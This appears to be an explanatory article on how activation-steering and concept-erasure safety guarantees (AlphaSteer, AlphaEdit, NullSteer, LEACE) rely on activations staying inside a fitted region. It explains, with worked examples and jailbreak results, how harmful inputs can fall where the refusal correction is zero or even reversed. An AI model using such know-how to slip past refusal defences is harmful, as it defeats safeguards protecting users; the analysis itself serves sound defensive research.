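# Inputs that push a neural network's activations outside the region where its safety guarantees hold

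## What a representation-level guarantee assumes about activations

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of intermediate calculations, which produce lists of numbers called activations. A good deal of work on AI safety deals with these activations. Researchers read them to recognise a harmful request, alter them so that the network declines it, or try to prove that no activations within some range can lead to a forbidden result. Some of these methods come with mathematical proofs, but the proofs often assume that the activations lie in a region fitted to sample data. When an input produces activations outside that region, the proof is still correct but doesn't apply to that input. How useful the proof is in practice therefore depends on how easily inputs can push activations outside the region, and on whether anyone can notice when they do.

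### Activations, layers and directions

A network processes an input in stages called layers, which compute the functions g₁, g₂ and so on. The *activation* of an input x at layer l is h = gₗ(… g₂(g₁(x))), a vector of d numbers. This vector is also a point in d-dimensional space, so we can talk about the distance between two activations, a plane through several of them, or a region that contains them all.

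A language model computes many activations for one input. It first splits the text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and looks up a vector for each, called the token's embedding. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, later layers add to this vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the sum of the embedding and all layer outputs so far the *residual stream*. Each layer takes a linear projection of the stream as its input and adds a linear projection of its result back in. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. In papers on language models, "the activation" usually means the residual stream at one layer and one token position, often the last token of the prompt.

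Since everything in the stream accumulates by addition, researchers have looked for meaning in *directions*. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) describes the linear representation hypothesis as the claim that an activation decomposes into concepts, each with its own direction, roughly perpendicular to the others. Researchers can find a direction for refusal by taking the average activation on prompts that a model refuses and subtracting the average on prompts that it answers. Adding a multiple of the resulting vector while the model runs is the simplest form of *steering*, which means changing activations during a run to change behaviour.

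A *subspace* is the set of all weighted sums of a set of directions. In three dimensions it can be a line or a plane through the origin; in a residual stream it may have a few hundred dimensions inside a space of several thousand. Different layers can store different information in separate subspaces, and a single attention head (a component that moves information from one token position to another) often works with only 64 or 128 dimensions. In the models with wide residual streams that Elhage and colleagues examined, the token embeddings also lay mostly in a small fraction of the available dimensions. These findings make it plausible that the activations from some class of inputs, such as harmless requests, nearly fill a subspace much smaller than the whole space, and several guarantees start from that idea.

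### What a proof covers and what a test covers

Suppose an engineer adds a component to a network that computes Mh, for some fixed matrix M, and adds the result to the activation h. She chooses M so that Mh = 0 for each of a thousand sampled activations h₁, h₂, …. Because M is linear, it also sends every weighted sum a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … to zero. She therefore knows without an experiment that the component leaves every activation in the sample's span unchanged, including infinitely many that nobody ever computed. *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen et al., 2025) describes null-space steering, which uses this fact to protect a sample of benign activations.

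Suppose she also claims that the component makes the model refuse harmful requests, and tests this by running known attacks and counting refusals. The count is evidence about those attacks and, with some judgement, about similar ones, but a new attack can still disprove the claim. Both kinds of claim can be made about the same component, so a reader who hears that the method is "principled" or "provable" should ask which claim was proved.

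A statistical guarantee falls between deterministic verification, in which a solver decides whether a property holds throughout a given range of inputs, and testing, which searches widely for faults but cannot establish that none remain. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) write it as P(err ≤ ε) > 1 − δ, meaning that the error rate is at most ε with confidence above 1 − δ. They favoured this form because verification could not handle networks of the size in real use. By their account, even approximate verification, which is faster than exact solving, reached only about 10,000 hidden neurons in 2023, when networks in real use had millions. But the error rate in their formula is an average over a distribution of inputs, so the guarantee no longer applies if the inputs come from a different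 distribution or an adversary picks them.

### The form of the guarantee

Most representation-level guarantees fit one template. There is a set R of activations, the *assumed region*, and a property P, and the proof establishes that

for every activation h in R, property P holds.

The guarantee applies to a particular input x only if the activation h(x) lies in R. The mathematical proof cannot establish this, because whether h(x) lies in R is a fact about one input on one occasion. If h(x) lies outside R, the guarantee implies nothing about P, which may hold or fail badly.

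Any activation is the sum of a part s inside the span of the sample and a remainder r perpendicular to it. The matrix M was constructed so that Ms = 0, which means M(s + r) = Mr. The construction does not restrict Mr, and the designer usually wants M to have a strong effect on r, since a component that did nothing to any activation would have no purpose.

Some guarantees replace "for every h in R" with "on average over the distribution D". Concept erasure, which removes from activations the information a linear classifier could use to recover some attribute, relies on such guarantees. D then replaces R as the assumed region, and the guarantee doesn't apply to any individual activation.

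In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) addressed why anyone would accept a conditional guarantee when R could be the whole space. They studied an Audi network that computed an autonomous car's next waypoint from camera images, and wanted to show that it would never suggest steering far left on a road that bends right. No one can write "the road bends right" as a constraint on millions of pixels, so they trained a small classifier to recognise bending roads from the activation at a late layer. They then analysed only the few layers after it, checking whether any activation could satisfy the classifier and also produce the forbidden output.

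If R is the whole space, a successful proof covers every conceivable input. But the whole space contains vast numbers of activations that no image produces, and Cheng and colleagues judged this choice far too conservative. A tighter option is a set that program analysis proves to contain the activation of every possible input. A proof over that set would also cover every input, but attempts at such a proof still tend to fail because the possible inputs include images without any texture, which no road camera delivers. Cheng and colleagues instead used a polyhedron enclosing the activations of the training data, which came from one stretch of the German A9 motorway. With it they proved the claim about steering far left. They could not prove the stronger claim that the network never suggests steering straight on when the road bends right, and they suspected that the network itself was the cause.

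Using the smaller region made the guarantee conditional. Their polyhedron provably contains the training activations but may not contain those of new inputs, so they accepted the proof only together with a *runtime check*, which tests whether each new input's activation falls inside the polyhedron. The guarantee also assumes that the classifier correctly recognises bending roads in images it has never seen. If it misses them with probability γ, the claim holds only with probability 1 − γ, and even that requires the network to behave safely on any training images that the classifier missed.

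In general, enlarging the region R strengthens the guarantee but makes it harder, often impossible, to prove. The proof is easy when R is small, but safety then depends more heavily on the claim that activations stay inside R.

### Five things called "the region"

Papers describe the assumed region in loose terms such as "the data distribution", "the activation manifold" or "in-distribution activations". These terms refer to at least five different sets.

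The *support* of a distribution is, informally, the "smallest set of probability 1" (Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues, 2024, *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*). Formally, it is the intersection of all closed sets to which the distribution gives probability 1. The support depends on the distribution, so activations from English customer-service requests have a different support from activations from computer code. Researchers can't observe the support directly and have to infer it from a finite sample of its points.

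The term *data manifold* adds a claim about shape. A manifold of dimension k is a set that looks like flat k-dimensional space near every point. A circle, for example, is one-dimensional, and the surface of a ball is two-dimensional. In its simplest form, the manifold hypothesis is that data with D coordinates lie on an unknown smooth manifold of dimension lower than D. There is good evidence for this in images. *Dimension-independent rates for structured neural density estimation* (2024) cites an estimate of 25 to 40 dimensions for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs with many thousands of pixel values each. Researchers also use looser versions, in which the data gather near a manifold or the dimension varies from place to place. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (2022) argues for several disconnected manifolds rather than one.

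The evidence from language models is more mixed. Wurgaft and colleagues asked Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and averaged the activations at layer 28 by correct answer. The seven averages lay in order around a loop, and the researchers fitted a smooth curve through them. When they moved the activation along this curve, the model's answer passed through the days in sequence. When they moved it in a straight line between two days, the answer jumped between days that are not neighbours, and near the midpoint unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any day. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar effect for activations that encode a bell curve over numbers. Moving the activations in a straight line from a mean of 300 towards a mean of 700 produced a bell curve that was much too wide when the mean reached 500.

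These experiments show curvature in small families of related prompts, but they do not show that a model's activations as a whole form a manifold. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) explicitly declines to claim this, since its data cover only a few hundred facts per task, each in about 21 paraphrases. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, found evidence against the assumption in the network's first layer, the token embeddings. On a smooth manifold, the number of tokens within distance r of a given token should grow as a power of r, with the dimension as the exponent. The researchers tested for abrupt changes in the exponent and found tokens whose surroundings failed the test in all four open models they examined (GPT2, Llemma7B, Mistral7B and Pythia6.9B). The result concerns embeddings and not the deeper activations that most guarantees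 use, but anyone whose proof assumes that R is a smooth manifold still has to show that it is.

The *fitted subspace* is the span of a sample of activations, or of the few directions along which the sample varies most, so an engineer can compute it. Principal component analysis, the usual way to find those directions, assumes that the data concentrate around a flat set, which need not pass through the origin unless one requires it to. Flatness is a strong assumption. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared distances along the data with straight-line distances and found distortions large enough, for some concepts, to rule out a single flat description of the activation space. A subspace is also unbounded, so if it contains h, it contains every multiple of h, however large.

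The simplest *envelope* is a box, which records the lowest and highest values that each coordinate took in the sample. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, a neuron whose observed values run from −0.1 to 0.6 gets the interval [−0.1, 0.6], and any later value outside it counts as a violation. They found that boxes alone often enclosed too much empty space for their proofs to succeed, so in some cases they also recorded the lowest and highest differences between neighbouring neurons, which removes some of the box's corners.

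The *prompt-reachable set* contains every activation that some sequence of real tokens produces, sensible or not, so it does not depend on a sample. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, point out that a model has countably many possible prompts, and finitely many once its maximum prompt length is fixed. The reachable activations are therefore isolated points in a continuous space, and the paper calls everything between them a hole. This also affects the other definitions, because when a language model's prompts are bounded, the support of any distribution over them is, strictly speaking, a finite subset of these points, which a smooth manifold can only approximate.

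### An example in three dimensions

Suppose activations have three coordinates (x, y, z), and the sample consists of points (t, t + e, 0), where t is between −1 and 1 and e is between −0.1 and 0.1. Suppose also that the sample is large enough to cover these ranges, and that activations from future ordinary inputs follow the same rule.

The support is then a thin slanted strip in the plane z = 0, with x between −1 and 1 and y within 0.1 of x. A natural choice of data manifold is the segment from (−1, −1, 0) to (1, 1, 0), since no sample point is further than 0.1 from it. The fitted subspace is the whole plane z = 0, because the sample contains points in two independent directions. The box covers x from −1 to 1 and y from −1.1 to 1.1, with z = 0. Whether a given point is prompt-reachable depends on the network's weights and can't be determined from the sample alone.

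| Activation | In the span? | In the box? | In the support? | Distance from the support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, −0.9, 0) | yes | yes | no | about 1.2 |
| (5, 5, 0) | yes | no | no | about 5.6 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 2) | no | no | no | 2 |

Three guarantees, each with a correct proof, differ in which of these points they cover. The first is for an added component that applies a correction of size 10z, which is zero throughout the span. The second is for a later layer that computes x + y, which never exceeds 2.1 inside the box. The third is for another layer that computes the gap between x and y, which is at most 0.1 on the support.

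At (0.9, −0.9, 0), the correction and the sum are both 0, as proved over the span and the box, but the gap is 1.8, eighteen times its supposed limit. At (5, 5, 0), the correction is again 0, as proved, while the sum is 10. At (0.5, 0.5, 2), no guarantee applies and the correction is 20, yet the sum is 1 and the gap is 0, both within their bounds. Whether an activation is "inside the region" therefore depends on which region the proof used. A runtime check on the box would accept (0.9, −0.9, 0) without checking the gap.

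Adding the difference between neighbouring coordinates, as Cheng and colleagues did, fixes the envelope here. The recorded range of y − x is −0.1 to 0.1, which excludes (0.9, −0.9, 0) and shrinks the box to exactly the support. This works only because the data don't curve. Boxes, subspaces and polyhedra are all convex, so if they contain two points, they contain the whole line between them. Any convex region that contains points around a loop, like the weekday activations in Llama, therefore also contains the loop's empty middle. The straight path on which Wurgaft and colleagues saw the answers jump lies within the span of the activations used to compute its endpoints, and within any box around those activations.

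### How activations come to lie outside

The most ordinary cause is unfamiliar text. An *off-distribution input*, such as a request in a language missing from the sample, can produce an activation outside the fitted region without any harmful intent. An attacker can also search for text that does this, for example by adding an *adversarial suffix*, a string of real tokens chosen by computer to change the model's response. Other methods use vectors that are not text, either as a *soft prompt*, a sequence of optimised vectors fed in place of token embeddings, or through steering. Mishra and colleagues proved that steering almost surely produces states that no prompt matches exactly. A guarantee over the entire prompt-reachable set would cover any text, including hostile text, but not someone with direct access to the model's internals. A guarantee over a subspace or box fitted to ordinary prompts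 covers any activation inside it, whatever the source, but only measurement can show whether the activations from hostile text fall inside.

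## Guarantees that hold on a fitted subspace

When developers add a refusal vector to a model's activations, the vector acts on every prompt, so the model also starts refusing harmless requests. Null-space steering replaces the fixed vector with a correction that depends on the activation and is zero on a subspace fitted to activations from harmless prompts. Sheng and colleagues derive this method for language models, and other researchers have used the same algebra to edit a model's weights and to defend models that take images as input. In each case, the proof shows that the method preserves ordinary behaviour.

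### Deriving the correction

Ordinary refusal steering replaces an activation h with h + λr, where r is the refusal direction and λ sets the strength. AlphaSteer uses a matrix M to compute the added vector from h itself:

h′ = h + λMh.

The aim is for Mh to be zero on harmless prompts and close to r on harmful ones.

Let B be the matrix whose columns are the activations of N harmless prompts at one layer. The requirement for harmless prompts is then MB = 0, so every row of M must be perpendicular to every column of B. The vectors perpendicular to every column of B form its *null space* (strictly, its left null space).

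Finding the null space from B is slow when N is large, so Sheng and colleagues use BBᵀ, the *non-central covariance matrix*, which is d × d however many prompts there are. "Non-central" means that they do not subtract the average activation first. Subtracting it would be a mistake because M has to send whole activations to zero, including their average. BBᵀ and B have the same null space. If x is perpendicular to every column of B, then xᵀBBᵀ = 0. Conversely, if xᵀBBᵀ = 0, then xᵀBBᵀx = 0. This is the squared length of Bᵀx, so x must be perpendicular to every column of B.

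BBᵀ has d perpendicular unit eigenvectors. The eigenvalue of an eigenvector u is the sum of (u · h)² over the sampled activations h, so an eigenvalue of zero means that no sampled activation has any component along u. Let U be the matrix whose columns are the eigenvectors with zero eigenvalues, and let P = UUᵀ. P is a projector that keeps the part of an activation along these eigenvectors and drops the rest, so PB = 0. Therefore, MB = LPB = 0 for any matrix of the form M = LP.

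Sheng and colleagues use the free choice of L to deal with harmful prompts. Let A hold the activations of a sample of harmful prompts, and let R be a matrix of the same shape in which every column is r. They choose the L that minimises

‖LPA − R‖² + α‖LP‖²,

where the second term penalises large maps to avoid overfitting. The solution is

L = RAᵀP(PAAᵀP + αP)⁺,

with ⁺ for the pseudoinverse, which stands in for the inverse when a matrix has none.

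The formula simplifies further. Since every column of R is the same vector, r factors out on the left, which leaves L = rwᵀ for a single vector w. The correction is then

λMh = λ(w · Ph)r.

The method computes one number, w · Ph, and adds that multiple of the refusal vector. The goal of fitting is to bring this number close to 1 on the harmful training prompts. The number is 0 on the harmless sample because Ph is 0 there.

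### Where the zero becomes approximate

For Llama-3.1-8B, d is 4,096. Sheng and colleagues fitted P to more than 14,000 harmless prompts: 10,000 general instructions from the Alpaca dataset, 4,000 prompts from the Coconot dataset, and 900 mathematics problems. That many activations with even slight random variation will span the entire space. No eigenvalue is then exactly zero, so P is the zero matrix and no steering is possible.

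The eigenvalues they measured fall steeply towards zero, so they treat the smallest ones as zero. The fraction p is typically 0.6, which for Llama means about 2,458 of the 4,096 directions. They chose p and the layers to steer based on how well the size of the correction separated harmless prompts from harmful ones. The fitted subspace therefore depends partly on tuning, and harmless activations have components outside it.

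When small eigenvalues are treated as zero, Ph need not be exactly zero for the sampled activations, but it is bounded. If μ is the largest eigenvalue treated as zero, every sampled activation satisfies ‖Ph‖² ≤ μ, and the average of ‖Ph‖² over the sample is the sum of the discarded eigenvalues divided by N. These results apply only to the sampled activations. For new harmless prompts, Sheng and colleagues measured the share of an activation's squared length that lies in the 40% of directions they kept as the harmless subspace. On Llama, this share ranged from 0.959 to 0.993 across layers. If the remainder lies in the range of P, then Ph is still about 8% to 20% as long as h (the square roots of 0.007 and 0.041). The correction can still be small if the remainder is nearly perpendicular to w.

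The activations in B also come only from the last token of each prompt. Activations at earlier positions, or at the tokens of the model's own answer, may be distributed differently, and the proof covers them only if they lie in the same subspace. There is some evidence that the choice of activations matters. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025), which proposes a competing method, fitted AlphaSteer on averaged activations instead because this gave a more robust trade-off between steering and preserved ability. AlphaSteer still had a worse trade-off than the competing method on all three models tested, most clearly on Qwen 2.5 7B. The researchers had an interest in their own method doing better, although their change helped AlphaSteer.

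### The correction outside the subspace

For an activation outside the fitted subspace, the construction implies an upper limit:

‖λMh‖ ≤ λ‖LP‖ · ‖Ph‖,

where ‖LP‖ is the largest factor by which the map can stretch a vector. The correction is small when Ph is small. It also grows in proportion to Ph, so it has no fixed ceiling. And there is no lower limit at all, which means that a harmful prompt may get a tiny correction even if Ph is large.

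Suppose activations have three coordinates, and those of harmless prompts fill the plane where the third is zero. Then P is diag(0, 0, 1), which keeps only the third coordinate. Let the refusal vector be r = (1, 0, 0) and the strength λ = 1, and suppose the harmful training prompts have activations (0, 1, 2) and (1, 1, 2). With a negligible penalty α, the least-squares fit gives w = (0, 0, ½), so an activation (x, y, z) receives the correction (z/2)r. For both harmful training prompts, this correction is exactly r, as intended.

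A harmful prompt with activation (4, −3, 0) gets no correction because its third coordinate is zero, even though it looks nothing like any of the training prompts. The model responds as if the defence were absent. A harmless prompt in an unfamiliar format might have activation (1, 1, 6). It gets a correction of 3r, three times the push towards refusal that the harmful training prompts received.

The linear formula can also produce the wrong sign. An activation of (1, 1, −4) gets −2r, which pushes the model away from refusing. Sheng and colleagues mention in their ethics statement that someone could deliberately fit the map to −r to help jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer what it should refuse. The formula could have the same effect by accident on an input far from both samples. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens.

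With thousands of dimensions instead of three, Ph can also be long but perpendicular to w, and the correction is then again zero. A large ‖Ph‖ therefore means that the proof does not cover an input, but we can't infer from it whether the model will be steered, or in which direction.

### AlphaSteer's results

Sheng and colleagues tested the method on three open models with seven jailbreak methods, each applied to 100 harmful questions. They fitted L on 2,000 harmful prompts that included none of the seven attack types or the test questions. GPT-4o judged whether each response was a refusal. They measured utility as the average of four scores: compliance with 250 safe questions that sound dangerous (XSTest), performance on a general instruction-following benchmark (AlpacaEval), and accuracy on 100 problems from each of two mathematics benchmarks.

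| Model | Refused, no steering | Refused, AlphaSteer | Refused, plain refusal vector | Utility, no steering | Utility, AlphaSteer | Utility, plain refusal vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.4% | 92.7% | 100% | 67.1 | 67.3 | 29.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.6% | 97.3% | 100% | 77.6 | 75.9 | 19.7 |
| Gemma-2-9b | 24.7% | 98.1% | 99.4% | 63.8 | 62.4 | 2.4 |

The refusal figures are averages of the seven per-attack rates. For Llama, the paper prints slightly different averages, 48.0% and 91.9%, which do not match its own per-attack rates. With either set of averages, AlphaSteer keeps most of the plain vector's protection and nearly all of the model's usefulness on these benchmarks. Only the preservation of usefulness is supported by a proof, and that proof applies to the benchmarks only to the extent that their activations lie in the fitted subspace.

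The largest gap between AlphaSteer and the plain vector is on Cipher, an attack that hides the request in a code. Llama refuses 100% of Cipher prompts with the plain vector but only 63% with AlphaSteer. Both methods add a multiple of r. AlphaSteer's multiple may be too small for many Cipher prompts because w · Ph is small, which could happen if their activations lie mostly in the harmless subspace. Sheng and colleagues did not test this explanation.

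Other AlphaSteer results bear indirectly on the subspace explanation. Raising p from 0.6 to 0.9 and then 0.99, which shrinks the protected subspace, increased the refusal rate on Cipher from 63% to 98% and then 100%. Utility fell from 67.3 to 63.4 and then 42.1. The explanation predicts this pattern, but changing p also changes w, and a stronger push on every prompt would produce a similar one. The refusal rate was also higher at p = 0.3 (70%) than at 0.6, which the explanation does not predict. Qwen and Gemma refused every Cipher prompt under AlphaSteer, so the lower refusal rate on Llama is not a general property of coded text. A direct test would compare w · Ph for the prompts that Llama refused and the ones it answered.

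A modest shortfall in the correction could greatly reduce the refusal rate. Sheng and colleagues also tried FlipAttack, which disguises requests by flipping characters or words. On one variant, the refusal rate was 2% at a strength (λ) of 0.4, 49% at 0.45 and 99% at 0.5. The correction at a layer is proportional to λ(w · Ph), so lowering w · Ph by 10% reduces the correction there as much as lowering λ by 10%. On this variant, lowering λ by 10%, from 0.5 to 0.45, roughly halved the refusal rate.

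The AlphaSteer paper also reports an adaptive attack, in which an optimiser with full access to the steered model searched for adversarial suffixes. After 200 steps, the model refused 95.5% of the requests with AlphaSteer, 79.5% with the plain refusal vector and 57.5% without steering. However, the bound still allows harmful inputs to receive no correction, and a failed search of 200 steps cannot show that no text produces such inputs.

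### Harmless prompts unlike the sample

The guarantee for harmless prompts is easier to test because it yields a definite prediction that utility should fall as test prompts leave the fitted subspace. Sheng and colleagues refitted P for Llama with 3,000 harmless prompts instead of the full set. A smaller share of test activations fell inside the subspace, utility dropped from 67.3 to 52.9, and compliance with XSTest's safe questions went from 91.2% to 58%. With 1,000 prompts, utility was even lower.

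With 1,000 prompts, the activations span at most 1,000 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions, so at least 3,096 eigenvalues are exactly zero. That is more than the 2,458 that the method discards at p = 0.6. If p stayed at 0.6, the theorem therefore held exactly, with zero correction on the whole sample. Harmless prompts still fared worst in this experiment. The guarantee covers only the small region spanned by the sample, and most new prompts fall partly outside it.

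Sheng and colleagues also removed all mathematics from the harmless sample and tested on mathematics. Coverage fell only from 0.97 to 0.92, and accuracy hardly changed. The largest drop, for Qwen on grade-school problems, was from 95% to 91%, which could easily be chance with 100 questions per benchmark. General instructions therefore seem to use most of the directions that mathematics problems use. However, this was a mild test of unfamiliar inputs, since coverage stayed high.

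In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test on prompts that resemble attacks. For each of four models, they collected 50 harmful prompts that the model had answered. They had another language model write variations on each prompt: 19 that kept the harmful intent, five harmless ones with the same structure, and five harmless ones that reused the dangerous words. An automatic classifier, which agreed with human annotators on 92.6% of a checked sample, recorded whether the model refused.

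| Model | Harmless variants answered, no steering | Harmless variants answered, AlphaSteer | Harmful prompts refused, no steering | Harmful prompts refused, AlphaSteer | Change in MMLU accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98.6% | 94.2% | 40.1% | 92.5% | −4.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 99.2% | 95.8% | 32.2% | 73.2% | −10.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.1% | 73.8% | 31.2% | 87.7% | −2.5 |
| Gemma-3-4b | 98.8% | 94.8% | 18.2% | 65.8% | −10.2 |

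On Llama, AlphaSteer made the model refuse about a quarter of the harmless variants. Most of the refused prompts shared the attack's structure, and the model refused few of the prompts that shared only the attack's vocabulary. The formula allows this because, if the harmful training prompts share an unusual format, a vector w fitted to them can pick up the format as well as the harm. Canesse and colleagues report behaviour but not the size of Ph, so their results do not establish that these activations lay outside the subspace.

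The losses on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, are also hard to reconcile with the small utility losses that Sheng and colleagues found. The tuning and most of the models differed between the two studies, but both included Llama-3.1-8B. The discrepancy may arise because MMLU questions, each presented with five worked examples, are further from Alpaca instructions than Sheng and colleagues' benchmarks were.

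The proof evidently does not settle whether AlphaSteer does less damage than CAST (conditional activation steering) to prompts outside the sample. CAST has no null-space guarantee and adds the refusal vector only when an activation resembles those of harmful prompts. On all four models in Canesse and colleagues' tests, CAST lowered MMLU accuracy less than AlphaSteer did, by at most 3.4 points, but AlphaSteer did better on the harmless variants. Sheng and colleagues had found that CAST refused mathematics problems so often that accuracy fell to zero.

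### Editing weights with the same projector

Sheng and colleagues took the projector from *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a method for changing facts stored in a language model. Such methods treat a weight matrix W inside a layer as a memory. The layer computes a key k from the subject of a sentence, such as the Eiffel Tower, and the value Wk carries the associated fact. An edit changes W so that a chosen key returns a new value.

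AlphaEdit collects the keys of facts that should stay the same in a matrix K₀, builds the projection P from K₀K₀ᵀ, and replaces the weight matrix W with W + LP. Since PK₀ = 0, (W + LP)K₀ = WK₀, so every preserved key still returns its old value. L minimises the error on the new facts plus penalties on the size of the change and on disturbance to facts edited earlier. For a key k outside the span of K₀, the returned value changes by LPk, so the same bound applies. Unlike a steering correction, which lasts for one run, an edit changes the weights permanently.

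*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) repeated and extended the original experiments. After 2,000 edits, Llama3-8B preferred the new fact in 99.3% of cases, up from 7.8%. Its score on facts about closely related subjects, which the edits should leave unchanged, fell from 89.5% to 69.0%, close to the 67.9% in the original paper. So even where the method works as reported, it disturbs a substantial share of neighbouring facts, which K₀ may not cover.

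The results get much worse beyond the 3,000 edits in the original evaluation. After 5,000 edits, all four models tested had success rates between 48% and 50%, which is about chance because the metric compares the probabilities a model assigns to two answers. At 10,000 edits, Llama3-8B had recovered to 69% and GPT-J to 98%, but Suresh and Hariharan could not say whether the recovery was real or an artefact of the evaluation. Llama3-8B's refusal behaviour on XSTest also held steady until about 5,000 edits and then deteriorated sharply.

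Suresh and Hariharan conclude that the protection is bounded, and the algebra shows where it could fail. The sum of any number of edits of the form LP is still zero on keys for which Pk is exactly zero, so that guarantee holds however many edits are made. But as in AlphaSteer, the method treats near-zero eigenvalues as zero, so a small nonzero Pk can produce a large change as the accumulated L grows. Keys outside K₀'s span have no protection, and only the penalty term protects earlier edits. The study did not measure which of these caused the collapse.

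AlphaEdit also failed on two newer model families. Its success rate reached only 45% on Gemma-2, and on Phi-3 it rose only from 46% to 49%. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that Gemma-2's extra normalisation step, which rescales the output of the edited layer, invalidates the projection's assumptions. That could well explain why edits fail to add new facts. The preservation result would still hold, because if W + LP and W give the same output for a key, any later step gives the same result too. For Phi-3, they suggest that the software located the wrong keys. The theorem would then still hold, but for a subspace unrelated to the facts the user wanted to preserve.

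### The version for vision-language models

Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models*, apply the construction to models that take images along with text. Their method, NullSteer, fits P to the activations of harmless image–text pairs. It then adds a term to the objective for L, based on how a harmful input's activation changes when they mask the most influential parts of the image. They intend the term to suppress harmful directions, but as printed it rewards corrections that resemble them. The printed solution also does not minimise the printed objective. The guarantee for harmless inputs holds for any L, so neither problem affects it.

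In the NullSteer experiments, utility stopped improving after about eight harmless activations. Eight activations span at most eight dimensions, so an exact guarantee based on them covers only a small part of the activation space. Yet the models scored about as well with NullSteer as without it on two general benchmarks. Perhaps the harmless activations in these tests lay mostly in those few directions, or perhaps the correction was mild on other harmless inputs. Eight activations probably would not suffice for a more varied set of prompts, since AlphaSteer lost considerable utility when its sample shrank to 3,000.

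Against the strongest image attack on MiniGPT-4, NullSteer reduced the attack success rate from 53.6% to 7.3%. At one fixed limit on how far the attacker could alter the image, an adaptive attack built with full knowledge of the defence succeeded 19.3% of the time, compared with 13.6% for an attack built without regard to it and 49.1% with no defence.

Zhu and colleagues also fitted the correction to images with small adversarial changes and tested it on unfamiliar attacks, using images that embed the harmful request itself. In the hardest of these tests for Qwen2-VL, the correction reduced the attack success rate from 61.3% to 38.5%. On MiniGPT-4, it reduced the success rate of the same kind of attack from 43.3% to 6.3%. ASTRA, an earlier steering defence without the null-space constraint, scored 40.0% and 8.8% on the same two tests, so the constraint made little difference to protection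 against unfamiliar attacks.

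## Guarantees that hold on average over a distribution

Linear concept erasure hides an attribute, such as a person's gender, from linear models like logistic regression. Its guarantee holds only on average over a population of inputs, whereas the guarantee for null-space steering covers every activation in a subspace. *LEACE* (least-squares concept erasure; Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) gives the exact condition for the erasure guarantee and the smallest edit that achieves it.

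### Linear guardedness

Let h be the activation of an input drawn at random from a distribution D, and let z be 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. A linear reader predicts z from b + w · h, and a loss function scores the prediction. The activations *linearly guard* the concept if, for every loss that is convex in the prediction, no linear reader has a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction, which ignores h. The usual training losses, such as squared error and cross-entropy, are convex.

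Belrose and colleagues proved that linear guardedness is equivalent to a simple condition on averages:

E[h | z = 1] = E[h | z = 0].

The mean activation must be the same for inputs with and without the concept. This is equivalent to zero covariance between the concept label z and every coordinate of the activation h, since each covariance is p(1 − p) times the difference in that coordinate's means, where p is the share of inputs with the concept.

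If the means are equal, no linear reader can beat the best constant prediction. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex loss over a group is at least the loss of the group's average prediction. For a linear reader, that average is the prediction at the group's mean activation, which is the same for both groups, so always predicting that value does at least as well. If the means differ, start from the best constant prediction under cross-entropy. Moving the weights w slightly towards the difference in means lowers the loss, so the concept is not guarded.

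The theorem covers only convex losses, and the error rate is not convex, so a linear classifier can still detect a linearly guarded concept with high accuracy. Suppose that half of all inputs have the concept, and that h is a single number that equals 0 when the concept is absent. When the concept is present, h is 1 nine times out of ten and −9 otherwise, so its mean is also 0. The concept is linearly guarded, yet the rule "present if h is above ½" is right 95% of the time. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, similarly point out that a linear score can rank members of two groups differently even when the group means are equal.

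### The eraser

Let Δ be the difference between the two mean activations, h̄ the overall mean and Σ the covariance matrix of the activations. For a concept that is either present or absent, and an invertible Σ, the LEACE formula reduces to

h′ = h − t(h)Δ, where t(h) = ΔᵀΣ⁻¹(h − h̄) / ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ.

The number t(h) is, on average, exactly 1 higher when the concept is present, so subtracting t(h)Δ removes the difference between the means. Of the many linear measurements with this property, LEACE uses the one with the smallest variance, which minimizes the average squared change to the activations. This measurement gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot for other reasons.

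All the quantities in the formula (Δ, h̄ and Σ) are averages over D. If another population has a mean difference Δ′, the eraser changes it to Δ′ − cΔ for some number c, which is zero only if Δ′ is a multiple of Δ. The eraser therefore works on a new population if the concept shifts the mean along the same line as before, by any amount.

Erasing information at one layer changes the distribution of activations at all later layers, so erasers fitted on the unmodified model may fail when they are all switched on together. When Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information at every layer of several language models, they therefore worked from the first layer to the last, fitting each eraser on activations that the earlier erasers had already changed. In Meta's LLaMA 7B, the erasure raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random directions left it at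 0.69. They concluded that the model relies heavily on linearly encoded parts of speech.

### A change in the mix of inputs

Suppose the inputs come from two subgroups, A and B, and half the inputs in each have the concept. Along one axis x, the concept raises activations by 1 in subgroup A and lowers them by 1 in subgroup B.

| Subgroup | Concept | x | Share of inputs, equal mix | Share of inputs, 80/20 mix |
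|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | present | +½ | 25% | 40% |
| A | absent | −½ | 25% | 40% |
| B | present | −½ | 25% | 10% |
| B | absent | +½ | 25% | 10% |

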